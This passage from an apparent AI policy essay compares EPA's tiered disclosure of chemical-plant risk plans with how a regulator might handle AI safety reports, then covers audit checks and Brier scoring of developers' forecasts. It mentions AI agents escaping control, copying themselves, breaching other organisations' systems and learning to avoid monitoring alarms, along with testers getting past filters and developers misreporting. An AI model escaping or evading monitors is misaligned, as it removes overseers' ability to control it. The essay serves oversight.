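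EPA and DOJ's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) summarises the results. Public access would create incentives to reduce the risk of accidents, but an online database would increase the risk of deliberate releases, and one successful attack could do more harm than many accidents. The two agencies therefore created several levels of access:

- Online, anyone could read most of a plant's plan, including its accident history and the steps it was taking to prevent accidents.
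- Anyone could submit an address and learn whether it might lie in a plant's danger zone, then ask officials which plant it was.
- At 50 or more federal reading rooms, anyone with photo identification could read the full analyses of up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, and of any plant near their home or workplace. They could take handwritten notes but not copies.
- Local emergency planners could show residents the analyses for nearby plants.

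The monthly limit made comparing targets slow. Studying 1,200 plants would have taken ten years, but a parent worried about the plant next to a school needed only one visit. The assessment also found that people were far more likely to respond to information that someone had already interpreted for them, so the address lookup may have been more useful to most residents than the full analysis.

There is less evidence that any of this made people safer. The government's finding about incentives was a prediction it made before the reading rooms opened. Comparing accident rates before and after wouldn't settle the matter, because plants had only recently started writing the plans and taking the precautions in them. The absence of an attack wouldn't prove that secrecy had prevented one, either. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA ended the compromise by taking the rest of the plans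 off its website as well.

### Levels of access for AI misuse

An AI regulator could divide the hospital scenario in a similar way. The public would see the trigger, the share of testers' attempts that got past the safeguards (2%), the harm to patients and the promise to restrict the model within 24 hours. Hospitals and their suppliers would also learn which systems attackers would probably target, perhaps through a tool that lets them look up the software they use. Only the regulator and its testers would see how the successful attempts worked.

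Access at the most restricted level would have to be tighter than in a reading room. A terrorist who had read a plant's analysis still had to get to the plant and breach a tank. Someone who knew how to get past a model's filter could do it from home within minutes and share the method with thousands of people. But a developer may be able to fix a filter within weeks, while a chlorine tank stays dangerous for decades. The regulator could therefore publish many details once the fix had passed a test.

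Loss-of-control scenarios pose an unusual problem because future AI models may train on whatever developers publish. A model trained on a detailed account of how an alarm works could learn to avoid setting it off.

The EPA and the Justice Department decided which parts of the chemical plans were too dangerous to put online, whereas under SB 53 developers redact their own documents. If the regulator listed what developers must publish and what they may withhold, developers would find it harder to pass off an embarrassing weakness as a dangerous one. The list could, for example, require them to publish their total shutdown times, which would be of little use to a criminal.

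### What each check can find

| Check | What it can detect | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance of the process | The drill never took place, or the log shows nine hours and the report says seven | The estimate that agents need six hours to copy themselves is far too generous |
| Expert review with access to internal evidence | An unrealistic assumption, or a safeguard that is weaker than the report suggests | Evidence the developer didn't show, and changes after the review |
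| Protected whistleblowers | Someone warned staff about an unannounced drill, or lawyers cut the worst scenario | Mistakes that nobody inside the company has noticed |
| Investigation after an incident | Earlier failures that the company hadn't disclosed | Weaknesses that haven't yet caused an incident |

Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they say nothing they saw suggests the report is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they do more testing and say whether they think the report is right. When auditors examine financial forecasts, they can confirm that the figures follow from the assumptions, but they normally say only whether anything suggests the assumptions are unreasonable. They don't promise that the forecast will come true, and an auditor of AI scenarios couldn't either.

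The break-in at Hugging Face shows what different checks might have caught. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. An auditor could have compared OpenAI's statements about monitoring with its alert logs, and an expert could have asked whether those alerts would enable staff to recognise an escape, and how long that would take.

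Expert reviewers can find problems that never appear in public, as METR's reviewers did with Anthropic's monitoring. A mandate would make such reviews more reliable if it let reviewers pick a random sample of records, so that the developer couldn't choose the most flattering ones.

Employees can expose a false statement only if they see it, so a mandate could require the developer to show the finished report to the staff it describes. The engineer on duty would then know if the company had falsely claimed that she could order a shutdown without waking an executive.

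Even an investigator with legal powers may get incomplete information. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

Penalties can deter a developer from inventing its answers, but only if the regulator has some chance of noticing. If a developer could save $2 million by inventing them, and the regulator had a 10% chance of noticing, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to deter it. SB 53's maximum is $1 million. The EU's maximum is 3% of revenue, or $1.8 billion for a developer with $60 billion in revenue, which would be enough even if the chance of detection were only slightly above 0.1%. Penalties should apply to false statements and missing answers. If developers were also fined for honest forecasts that turned out wrong, they would write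 forecasts too vague to be wrong.

### Scoring the forecasts afterwards

An honest developer can still be wrong every year. Nobody can score a scenario directly, because it isn't a forecast. But a developer can record dated probabilities for measurable events connected to the scenario, and give the regulator a copy that the developer can't change later.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score is the mean of (p − o)² across all the events forecast, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

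The table scores an invented developer and an outside reviewer on four events in 2027.

| Event | Happened? | Developer's p | (p − o)² | Reviewer's p | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads at least 50% of research tasks by June | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Testers get past the filter more than 1% of the time in the second quarter | Yes | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| By the end of April, a drill without the first alarm takes less than six hours | No | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
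| The automatic monitor passes an outside test by August | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.325** | | **0.165** |

The developer would have done better by answering 50% every time, mainly because it was so confident about the drill. Four events are too few to distinguish poor judgement from bad luck. But if five developers each logged four events a quarter, the regulator would have 80 results a year and could start to see whether safeguards usually arrive later than developers predict.

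The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its filter will fail a test. If it logs 30%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it logs a more reassuring 10%, its expected score worsens to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. The difference is the square of the understatement, 0.2² = 0.04.

A slightly worse score would do little to deter a developer that fears a lawsuit from misreporting its probabilities, so the regulator might keep the individual probabilities confidential and publish only the scores. The regulator would also have to choose the events, because otherwise a developer could improve its score by predicting things that were almost certain.

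Direct scoring fails for rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year, another puts it at 2%, and the second is right. There is still an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that ten years will pass without one. The first forecaster would then score 0.000001 and the second 0.0004. Lower is better, so the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of 20 would have the better score. If the catastrophe did happen, their scores for that year would be 0.998 and 0.960, but the comparison would come too late to help.

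Smaller failures happen often enough for a regulator to score forecasts of them. If a developer expected to lose control of agents in tests 80 times a year, the regulator could tell within months whether the true number was closer to 40 or 400. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, it would also need to know how often such an incident leads to catastrophe, and scoring would hardly test that rate. If 1 in 1,000 did, 80 incidents would mean a chance of about 8% a year, but if it were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 0.08%.

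The regulator could learn more by scoring forecasts of the steps in between, such as how many escaped agents reach the internet, how many of those get into another organisation's computers, and how many are still running after six hours. Each step is rarer than the one before, so there is less evidence about the steps closest to catastrophe. Some forecasts also apply only if a particular event happens, such as a claim that staff would notice 1,000 escaped agents within two hours. The regulator can't score that claim until 1,000 agents escape, but it can test the claim by staging the escape as a drill.
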